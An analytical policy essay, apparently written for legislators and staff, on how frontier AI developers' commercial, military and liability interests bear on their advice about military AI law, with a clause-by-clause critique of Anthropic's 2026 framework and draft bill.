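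People have a conflict of interest when they owe someone honest judgment on a question and also stand to gain from one of the answers. Having a conflict is not in itself wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has one even if she would rule fairly. A company that asks a senator for a tax break does not, because nobody expects it to be impartial, but it does have one when the government asks for its expert advice. Officials can have conflicts too, for example if they hope to work later for a company they now regulate. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

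Regulatory capture is the result when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, which can lead to capture but can also improve a law. For example, a weapons maker might point out that a bill's definition would accidentally ban the automatic guns that protect warships. If the committee corrects the definition, both the company and the public benefit.

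Honest error is harder to tell apart from self-interest, because people easily come to believe what is profitable for them. A single mistake proves little either way. But honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them, so if a company's errors nearly always benefit it, they are probably not all accidents.

### Military revenue

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is the best evidence on what the Pentagon buys from frontier developers. The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with four developers. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

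All four companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They were to comment on its strategies for adopting frontier AI and forecast the risks of coming models, including their own, and they could receive briefings on its missions and future plans. Google was also to hold seminars on responsible AI. This is a conflict of interest, because the Pentagon is paying the companies to help it decide how much AI to adopt and how dangerous that would be, and they will sell more if it adopts more.

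Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts so far have offered little evidence and leaned towards speculative dangers that suit the companies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she co-wrote, objects, as the AI Now Institute does, to sellers setting the risk thresholds. Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest. The Pentagon still has a decent reason to ask the companies for forecasts, since hardly anyone else knows what their next models will do. It needs both their forecasts and someone else to check them.

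The government blacked out the records' descriptions of work added later and the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. That amendment also allows OpenAI to place engineers with military commands. The papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept had not yet received their contracts for classified networks, which may include one. Two documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause.

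Some readings of the records go too far. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that companies with "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons had long since signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The clause refers to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and the last term could mean a cargo drone. The Intercept also has an interest of its own, since it discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

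The contract money is minor for Anthropic. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion, so a full $200 million contract would add about 0.15% to that. Access to Pentagon planning may matter more to the company than the fee.

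Military sales are most of a defence AI firm's business. A rule that adds a year of testing could make the firm miss a product cycle or, if it is small, put it out of business. Such firms therefore have a strong interest in faster buying. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) notes that the story of how the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often begins with a 1993 dinner for contractors. That story suits newcomers because it blames the old suppliers and procedures. The government also has an interest in it. According to the Brennan Center, a think tank critical of the Pentagon's safeguards, the Defense Innovation Unit has fast-tracked contracts for experimental drones and promises that the drones will make combat cheaper.

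### The drone-swarm proposal

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit announced a contest worth up to $100 million for software that lets troops direct drone swarms, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had entered while negotiating with the Pentagon over its limits on military use.

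According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, Anthropic proposed that Claude turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinate the drones. Claude would not have chosen targets or made weapons decisions, and people could have watched the system and shut it down. Anthropic did not win a place. The Bloomberg story carried by NDTV reports that SpaceX and xAI won one with a joint entry.

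The evidence for the bid is weaker than the evidence for the contracts. The Pentagon's announcement confirms the contest but not who entered, the proposal itself is not public, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. Anthropic declined to comment, so it neither confirmed nor denied the bid.

If the account is accurate, the bid is consistent with Anthropic's public objection to AI that selects and engages targets without human oversight. But the contest was designed to go further, with later stages that called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A winner with that objection would have had to drop out at some point or supply one part of a system that did the rest.

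The proposal also shows that Anthropic has a commercial stake in how a statute defines the AI it restricts. A product like this one would stay legal if the statute restricted AI that "selects and engages" targets, but would be banned if it restricted any frontier model in the control chain of an armed swarm. Anthropic may have good technical reasons to prefer the narrower wording, but anyone who hears those reasons should know that it has tried to sell a product whose legality depends on that wording.

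A company can also profit through partners. NDTV reports that two defence technology companies named OpenAI in their bids. A developer whose own products have nothing to do with weapons may still have a strong interest in the rules for a partner's drone.

### Liability

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. In it, the company warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company facing that risk has good reason to care who pays when a weapon kills the wrong people.

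Military contractors are already shielded from many lawsuits over faulty designs. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the shield applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives contractors a selfish reason to be frank with the Pentagon, though not with the public. It is unclear what a "reasonably precise" specification would be for a machine-learning model, so contractors may well ask Congress to settle this in their favour.

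Requiring an officer to approve each strike can also protect the supplier, which can then blame a mistake on the officer rather than the software. Human approval may still be the right rule, but a supplier that argues for it should also accept responsibility for what its screen showed the officer.

Not knowing how its product is used can also protect a supplier. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had been used in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. That is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see such use. But a company without that information is also accountable for less, which weakens its incentive to ask for better records.

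### Advantage over rivals

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors gained. DW reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks, and left Anthropic out.

A law that imposed Anthropic's limits on every company would remove that advantage, so Anthropic would benefit commercially even if it supported the law purely on principle. The same applies to its wider policy on slowing AI development. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the other measures to bind the whole industry.

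A company's request for a common rule is not suspicious in itself. If caution is expensive, a cautious company loses customers to careless ones, and a common rule is the standard remedy. Legislators need to know whether the rule would burden competitors about equally. A fixed testing fee of $20 million would be a nuisance to a company with $131 billion but could put a start-up that makes one good drone out of business. Established suppliers sometimes welcome strict rules for this reason. For instance, a defence firm whose weapon had already passed the Directive's senior review would have little to fear from a slower review for later weapons.

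### Reputation with customers and staff

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A public stand against unreliable weapons also advertises the company to customers, such as banks, that want a careful supplier.

But the same stand can drive customers away. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its conflicts with the government could damage its standing with customers, partners, employees and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the stand has won the company more business than it has lost.

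Google faced a similar choice in the drone contest. It submitted one of the successful proposals but withdrew on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Frontier developers compete hard for researchers, some of whom will not work on weapons, so a developer's policy on military use also affects whom it can recruit.

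A defence AI firm has a different reputation to protect, because its customer is an officer who wants equipment that works and a supplier that won't withdraw in a crisis. This gives the firm a reason to play down limits and make every problem sound manageable. Palantir's assurance about the switch away from Claude fits that interest.

### Investors and share offerings

Anthropic filed for its share offering only weeks after Amodei argued for slowing development of the most advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Ortutay found that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. The listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

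Treating that phrase as a confession would be a mistake. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but not for listing too many. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus actually plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. Staff have been blunter elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason companies press on.

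A company's emphasis changes with its audience. The day after the Pentagon's formal letter arrived, Amodei assured readers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the designation's legal reach and the second a possible loss. But a staffer who reads only one of them will underestimate or overestimate what the refusal might cost Anthropic.

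Selling shares may also change what the company does, since shareholders could press it to take military work it would once have declined. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the stock less for that reason. But shareholders' influence will be limited because, as Mowshowitz explains, the founders hold a special class of share that will largely keep them in control.

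The prospectus also shows that Anthropic fears the government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company thinks its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in contracts or staff visas. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Claude models, and Anthropic had to disable them for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. After that, a company might soften what it tells Congress about the Pentagon. Testimony that favours the government may therefore be just as self-interested as the pro-company testimony critics usually look for.

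### Avoiding stricter rules

A company's most obvious interest is in having fewer rules. Birhane and colleagues cite a political fund that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg set up, which has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". They also say that each draft of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to write, was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Anthropic told investors that it too has backed political groups and expects to continue.

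In military AI, companies often avoid rules by making voluntary promises. OpenAI answered The Intercept by pointing to the red lines in its contract. A busy legislator might conclude from this that no law is needed, even though the contract can change without a vote, the public cannot read its section on oversight, and the promise binds only OpenAI.

### Two studies of industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry tries to influence the regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. They counted how many of the experts raised each channel of influence:

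| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and jobs | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that over-emphasises some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came first. A register of lobbyists records meetings, but not the problems that nobody put on the agenda. In weapons policy, such influence might produce a hearing devoted entirely to fully autonomous weapons, with no time left for the software that proposes names to an officer.

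The numbers reflect what these 17 experts thought of and don't measure how often or how well each channel works. Another 17 experts might have ranked the channels differently. The interviews also took place before the frontier developers won their large Pentagon contracts.

Birhane and colleagues worked from published material instead. They surveyed research and reporting on corporate influence and derived a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. Then they coded 100 news articles by hand, 25 to validate the list and 75 from Reuters to see how common each mechanism was. The articles appeared around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, about two and a half per article.

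The two most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaking or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint.

The total of 249 is less alarming than it sounds, because Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how far capture has gone. They chose articles around big regulatory events, when coverage will be full of companies arguing about rules, and they did not compare the results with another industry. Their categories are also wide. A developer that violates copyright may deserve a heavy fine, but the violation doesn't mean it has captured a regulator. The researchers still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which these counts do not adequately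 support. Their list of mechanisms is more useful, because a staffer can use it as a checklist.

Little of this material concerns weapons. Wei and colleagues asked about general-purpose AI, and one of the four events in the other study was the negotiation of a law that excludes military systems. The difference matters because the usual model of capture has an industry influencing a separate regulator, while in military AI the Pentagon writes the rules, buys the product and uses it. The Pentagon wants many of the same things as its suppliers, so the rules may be weak even without capture. It can also punish a supplier that asks for stricter limits, which is roughly the reverse of capture. Legislators should therefore examine the Pentagon's interests as carefully as a company's.

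### Interested parties can be right

A claim can be true even when a company benefits from it. Waymo's crash figures are good evidence, even though the company profits from them, because others can check them.

An interest affects how much weight to give a company's bare word. Someone who hears a statement should ask how likely the company would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two:

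odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a targeting system is reliable, and the maker says it is. If the maker would say so 95% of the time when the system is reliable and 80% of the time when it is not, the chance of reliability rises only to 54%. Now suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious fault, and the maker admits to one. If the maker would do so 30% of the time when the fault exists and 2% of the time when it does not, the chance of a fault rises to 94%. These figures are invented, but an admission that costs the company money can generally be much stronger evidence than a sales claim, which is nearly worthless as evidence in either direction.

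The same reasoning applies to critics. Campaign groups raise money by finding dangers, and newspapers gain readers by exposing them. Their documents deserve more attention than the language they use to describe those dangers.

### What a costly refusal shows

Public statements are weak evidence of commitment when the speaker has nothing to lose by making them. In 2015 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, when he had no such weapons to sell. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that his companies have since joined the Pentagon's drone contest despite his earlier stance.

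A refusal that costs money is better evidence if an insincere company would have been less willing to lose the money. Anthropic's refusal in February meets this condition fairly well. It put the Pentagon contract at risk, and Amodei knew of the threatened supply-chain designation when he refused. A company that only wanted to look principled could have kept the business by accepting the Pentagon's terms and publishing a list of red lines beside them, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

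Anthropic's refusal is decent evidence that it meant what it said. The designation threatened its commercial sales as well as its government work, and a company concerned only with its image would probably have been wary of a fight whose consequences it could not predict. The refusal could still have been marketing, because government work was under 1% of Anthropic's revenue and almost all the rest came from customers to whom it advertises its caution. The later share offering hardly weakens the evidence, since the company had many other reasons to grow.

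Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is a useful comparison because Google did not publicize it. The news came out about eleven weeks later, so the decision is very unlikely to have been meant to win public approval, though it may have been meant to avoid conflict with staff. Google also gave up less, because it kept its other Pentagon work.

A company's sincerity is of limited use to a legislator. Anthropic can sincerely believe that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and be mistaken, or it can be right and still propose a badly drafted law. Its drone-swarm bid suggests that it was sincere about one particular limit but still willing to pursue related business.

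### Weighing a claim

A legislator or staffer can apply all this to a particular claim in four steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it names a system, a use and, if possible, a number. "Our AI is safe" cannot be wrong in any useful sense, but "the seeker attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in a town" can.
2. Ask what evidence would show it to be false, who holds that evidence, and whether anyone independent can see it.
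3. Work out who gains if legislators believe it. Go through the six interests above, and include rivals, partners and the Pentagon.
4. Look up what the same company has told investors, customers and its own staff about the subject.

The answers to steps 2 and 3 determine how to treat the claim.

| | The speaker gains if people believe it | The speaker loses if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check it | Check it, and ignore who said it. Example: Waymo's crash rate | Accept it for now, and check it if much depends on it. Example: Anthropic's report that its models broke into outside systems |
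| Outsiders cannot check it | Give it almost no weight until the speaker supplies evidence. Example: Palantir's statement that removing Claude caused no trouble | Give it some weight. Example: Lindsey's statement that alignment training often generalises poorly |

Many claims fall between these categories, such as Amodei's statement that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost a customer over it, but the statement also improved the company's reputation and reduced its exposure to lawsuits, and it would hurt competitors if Congress turned it into law. Outsiders could check the claim with operational testing, but neither side has published any. The statement is therefore a good reason to require tests before anyone fields such a weapon, but not to ban these weapons permanently or copy a company's definition into a statute.

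## Checking a company's policy blueprint clause by clause

A company that wants to shape a law usually sends a blueprint, a proposal that can be anything from a few pages of principles to a draft bill. A blueprint may be sincere, well informed and mostly sound, but still contain one clause that makes the rest ineffective. Seven questions help to find such a clause.

| Question | A self-serving clause | A sound clause |
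|---|---|---|
| Whom and what do the rules cover? | Leaves out the author's riskiest product, or burdens mainly its rivals | Covers every product that can cause the harm |
| How does the text define its key words? | Uses terms that only the author can interpret | Uses terms that an outsider can check |
| Where do the thresholds sit? | Beyond almost anything likely to happen | At a level backed by evidence, which someone can revise |
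| What is exempt? | The author's best customers or most profitable uses | Uses that another named rule already covers |
| Who does the testing? | Someone the company picks, pays and can replace | Someone whom others qualify and assign |
| What may the government do? | Use a power so awkward that nobody will use it | Act quickly, with a prompt review by a court |
| Which other laws does it displace? | More than it replaces | Only those it replaces with something at least as strong |

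Applying the same concrete case to every clause helps, as does comparing what the company publishes with what it gives to legislators. Readers can make that comparison with Anthropic's two documents from 2026.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends requiring the companies that build the most capable models to test for four risks (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research), publish the results, admit outside evaluators, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the framework came out while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, preparing its share offering and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws.

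The second document is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated on Capitol Hill and Politico published on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages marked "privileged and confidential", with an empty section for findings and blanks for the size of some penalties. The draft does not name Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, acknowledged it in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said it translated the framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see what the ideas would look like as a bill. Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.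 A staffer who receives a company's draft should therefore ask who approved it.

### Scope, tested on a small munition

The framework covers a developer if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ operations (elementary calculations) to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The draft bill uses the same training threshold, counts later fine-tuning towards it, and also has a $500 million revenue test.

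These thresholds don't look self-serving, because Anthropic is far above them and the one for training compute is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with billions in revenue and spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, estimates that roughly five companies meet that description.

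When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that start-ups should be spared unnecessary burdens because they are "less likely to develop powerful models." That is sensible if the danger is a model that can help design a virus.

Now imagine a defence start-up with 40 employees and $30 million in revenue. It makes a loitering munition that picks its own targets with a small vision model. The model needs about 30 billion operations to process one image. Training takes roughly three times as many per image, because the software also has to work out how to adjust the model. The start-up has 800,000 images and goes through them 300 times:

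800,000 × 300 × 90 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is more than 400,000 times below the line. Changing the company's circumstances makes surprisingly little difference.

| Situation | Trains a model above 10²⁵ operations? | Passes the money test? | Duties under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up as described | No | No | None |
| It wins a large order and earns $2 billion a year | No | Yes | None |
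| It adds a frontier developer's language model to turn spoken orders into commands | Only the frontier developer does | Only the frontier developer does | The frontier developer's, for the language model |
| A frontier developer buys the start-up | Yes, but not the vision model | Yes | The frontier developer's, almost certainly not for the vision model |

The start-up would not have to produce a safety framework, a risk report or an incident report, or undergo an outside evaluation. The government could not use the draft bill to block its model. Directive 3000.09 would still require a senior review of the munition, and the law of armed conflict would still bind the army that launched it, but neither blueprint would add to those requirements.

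The third row is complicated because the draft bill counts fine-tuning towards the 10²⁵ operations, so a start-up that fine-tuned someone else's large model might itself count as having trained a frontier model. The committee should find out whether it would before the bill passes, because the answer also matters to defence contractors that adapt open-weight models.

Anthropic's framework is about other dangers, so it is not at fault for leaving out the munition, but legislators who passed such a law would be wrong to believe they had dealt with military AI. The amount of computing used to develop a seeker doesn't show whether it will confuse a bus with a troop carrier. A weapons law should define its scope by function, for example by covering all software that selects, engages or recommends targets, whatever its size and whoever makes it. If the cost of testing would then ruin small firms,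 it is better for the government to pay for the test range than to exempt the weapon.

### Definitions and thresholds

The framework defines catastrophic risk loosely, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends following California's SB 53. The draft bill also takes its numbers from California. It would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

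The draft bill uses the same threshold as California's law, but for a different purpose. In California's law, the definition mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess, manage and report, so a high threshold saves some paperwork. In the draft bill, it limits when the government can step in, so a threshold that is too high leaves people in danger. This is a stronger objection than the one in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which jokes that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem, because any threshold excludes cases just below it. Cimino defended the figures as existing state standards but conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

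How a law counts harm can matter more than the threshold it sets. A bill published by the Illinois General Assembly uses the same figures but counts only harm "arising from a single incident". Suppose an army launches 400 of the start-up's munitions in a year, and a software fault sends one in ten into a civilian vehicle carrying four people. The fault kills 160 people, but no more than four in any one incident. Even if the bill covered the munition, these deaths would not count as a catastrophe under it.

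The model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses a better method, which also adds up the harm from a developer's models over any twelve months. This bill is aimed at frontier developers too, so it would not cover the start-up, but a weapons law could use the same method.

The framework would require developers to report any "loss of control" that causes death or injury, but it doesn't define the term. To a chatbot company, it suggests a model that evades its maker. In a war, the maker was never in control, and a drone may not respond to a recall order because the enemy is jamming the link. The duty to report would depend on whether that counts as loss of control, a malfunction or normal operation. A sound definition would specify who must be able to stop the system and how quickly.

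### What the exemptions leave out

Anthropic's framework has no clause on military use. It does not restrict autonomous weapons or mention the limits over which the company lost its Pentagon work. Anthropic's *Policy* page supports military use in general terms, arguing that democracies must adopt AI faster than authoritarian states, including for national defence, and lists Claude Gov among the company's products.

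An exemption can also enter a law through a borrowed definition. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" in its definitions. SB 53 excludes the same activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic recommends a definition in line with SB 53. A drafter who followed that advice exactly would therefore exempt lawful military use, even if the bill never mentioned the military.

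Such an exemption makes some sense because soldiers lawfully do things that would be catastrophic crimes if anyone else did them, and a civilian regulator in the Commerce Department is badly placed to supervise a war. But the exemption also suits every company that sells to the Pentagon. Offensive cyber operations are one of the framework's four risks, yet Claude Gov's terms allow customers to conduct them. Since the executive largely decides which military uses are lawful, it would also largely decide how far the exemption extends. A sound clause would specify which rule applies instead, such as the Directive's review, and require someone to report to Congress that the review took place.

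The FRONTIER Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Targeting products often combine software from several suppliers, so each supplier could use this wording to blame the others after a wrongful strike.

The framework has smaller exemptions that are easy to miss. A developer has to publish a system card, its report on a new model's abilities and test results, only when it releases the model for "general access". A version sold only to armed forces would not require one, even if its safeguards were looser than the public version's. The developer's six-monthly risk report should still cover that version, because it has to include all models served to outside customers, but the developer may redact the public copy for national security. An outside evaluator would see the full report, and legislators with clearance should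 have the same right.

Exemptions from liability are usually the clauses most valuable to a company. Fortune (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. Protection that begins only when the harm is very large is hard to justify except as a way to keep the developer in business. Anthropic's framework takes the opposite position, that obeying the federal rules should give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour under state law. That clause could cost Anthropic a great deal, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

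### Who does the testing

The framework proposes strong rules for evaluators, who would have no financial interest in the developer, see the unredacted risk report, and publish their own view of it. The company generally could not restrict what they published, apart from confidential details. That would rule out arrangements like the one for METR's October review, which Anthropic had the right to veto. The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. Its suggested remedies include licences, government ratings, pooled funding and random assignment.

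Little of this reached the draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine each developer every 180 days and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. But they would certify their own fitness for the work, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. By contrast, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would license and oversee evaluators.

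Bullock is probably right, because a rule against paying evaluators for a good result does not stop a company from hiring a different evaluator next time. Anthropic identified this problem in June and then circulated a draft that left out its own solutions. Cimino said the draft does not contain everything the company would like in law. That is plausible, but the missing parts would have made the evaluators independent.

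A weapons evaluator needs more than independence, because testing a munition takes different skills from testing a chatbot. A clause on weapons testing should specify the skills, security clearance and test range access that an evaluator needs.

### What the government may do

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The framework offers several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court or be limited to acting on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation. If a catastrophe were imminent, it might be allowed to act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

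The draft bill took one of the more restrictive routes. The Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, which could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge need not consider the harm from not suspending the model. He thinks such an order would probably be harder to get under the bill than under existing law.

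Calvin's first point is right as a matter of drafting, but it may matter less in practice, because a judge who had already found an imminent risk to more than 50 people would be unlikely to ignore them. The requirement to prove all this from scratch is more serious, because the department would depend heavily on an evaluator the developer chose.

Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compares it to the urgent orders that courts can issue over workplace dangers or chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the other side has notice, and that a dangerous AI model may do irreversible damage. He wants the government to block the model first and argue the case afterwards. The framework's temporary order, with quick review by a court, would meet most of both concerns, but oddly the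 draft bill does not use it.

Anthropic has reason to fear abuse, given the Pentagon's designation and the Commerce Department's June restrictions on two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the restrictions an unprecedented use of export control laws. These actions make it easy to see why the draft bill would forbid any other department, agency or office to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

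That clause could matter for weapons if an army found its language model inventing details about targets and wanted to switch it off the same day. Anthropic probably did not intend to make the defence secretary get a judge's ruling first, and Cimino says the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers. But a court would look to the bill's text before a company's posts about it. An added sentence would settle the matter by stating that nothing in the act limits the authority of the Department of Defense to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model in its own systems.

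### Which other laws the blueprint displaces

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Companies with customers in fifty states have an interest in preemption and a fair argument for it, because fifty different sets of reporting forms would not make anyone safer.

The framework would have Congress preempt state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. It would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. The draft bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would leave their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection in place. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.

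The draft bill fails the framework's own test because the federal rules it offers in exchange for preempting state laws are weaker than the framework's. It would also be hard to fix, since the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws preempted, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. A sound version would give an agency limited power to update the rules, or let the preemption expire after a few years.

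After the criticism, Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised a revision. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress will not support an AI law unless it restrains regulation somewhere. That may be true, but a company that offers this concession at the start has little left to negotiate with.

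OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June instead proposes "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a mark-up for the Institute for Security and Technology. How good this would be for the public depends on which laws OpenAI picked and whether states could still pass stricter ones.

State police forces buy drones and robots. A state might want to require an independent evaluation of any armed police drone that runs on a frontier model, and a broad ban on state evaluation rules could prevent that. For the armed forces, it matters more whether a new AI law displaces the Directive or the reporting duties in the NDAA, and drafters should specify this in the text.

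### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

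A proposal is at most an attempt at capture, and how well Sacks's charge holds up differs from clause to clause. Evaluators inside the labs are a fixed cost, which could favour established companies unless small ones are exempt. The waiting period looks more like a sacrifice, because it would mainly affect whoever has the strongest model, often Anthropic, and give competitors time to catch up. But if every leading lab had to wait, none would lose much ground to the others, which may be one reason the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

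Sacks also has an interest, since he advises a president who ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. His charge would have fit the October draft better, because weak evaluators, a blocking power that is hard to use and the loss of state laws are what one would expect from a captured process.

Anthropic's defence in October responded to critics who thought the bill too weak, whereas Sacks thinks the company wants too much regulation. A law can be expensive for newcomers and still be ineffective against the leading companies, so criticism from both sides doesn't prove that Anthropic found a sensible middle.

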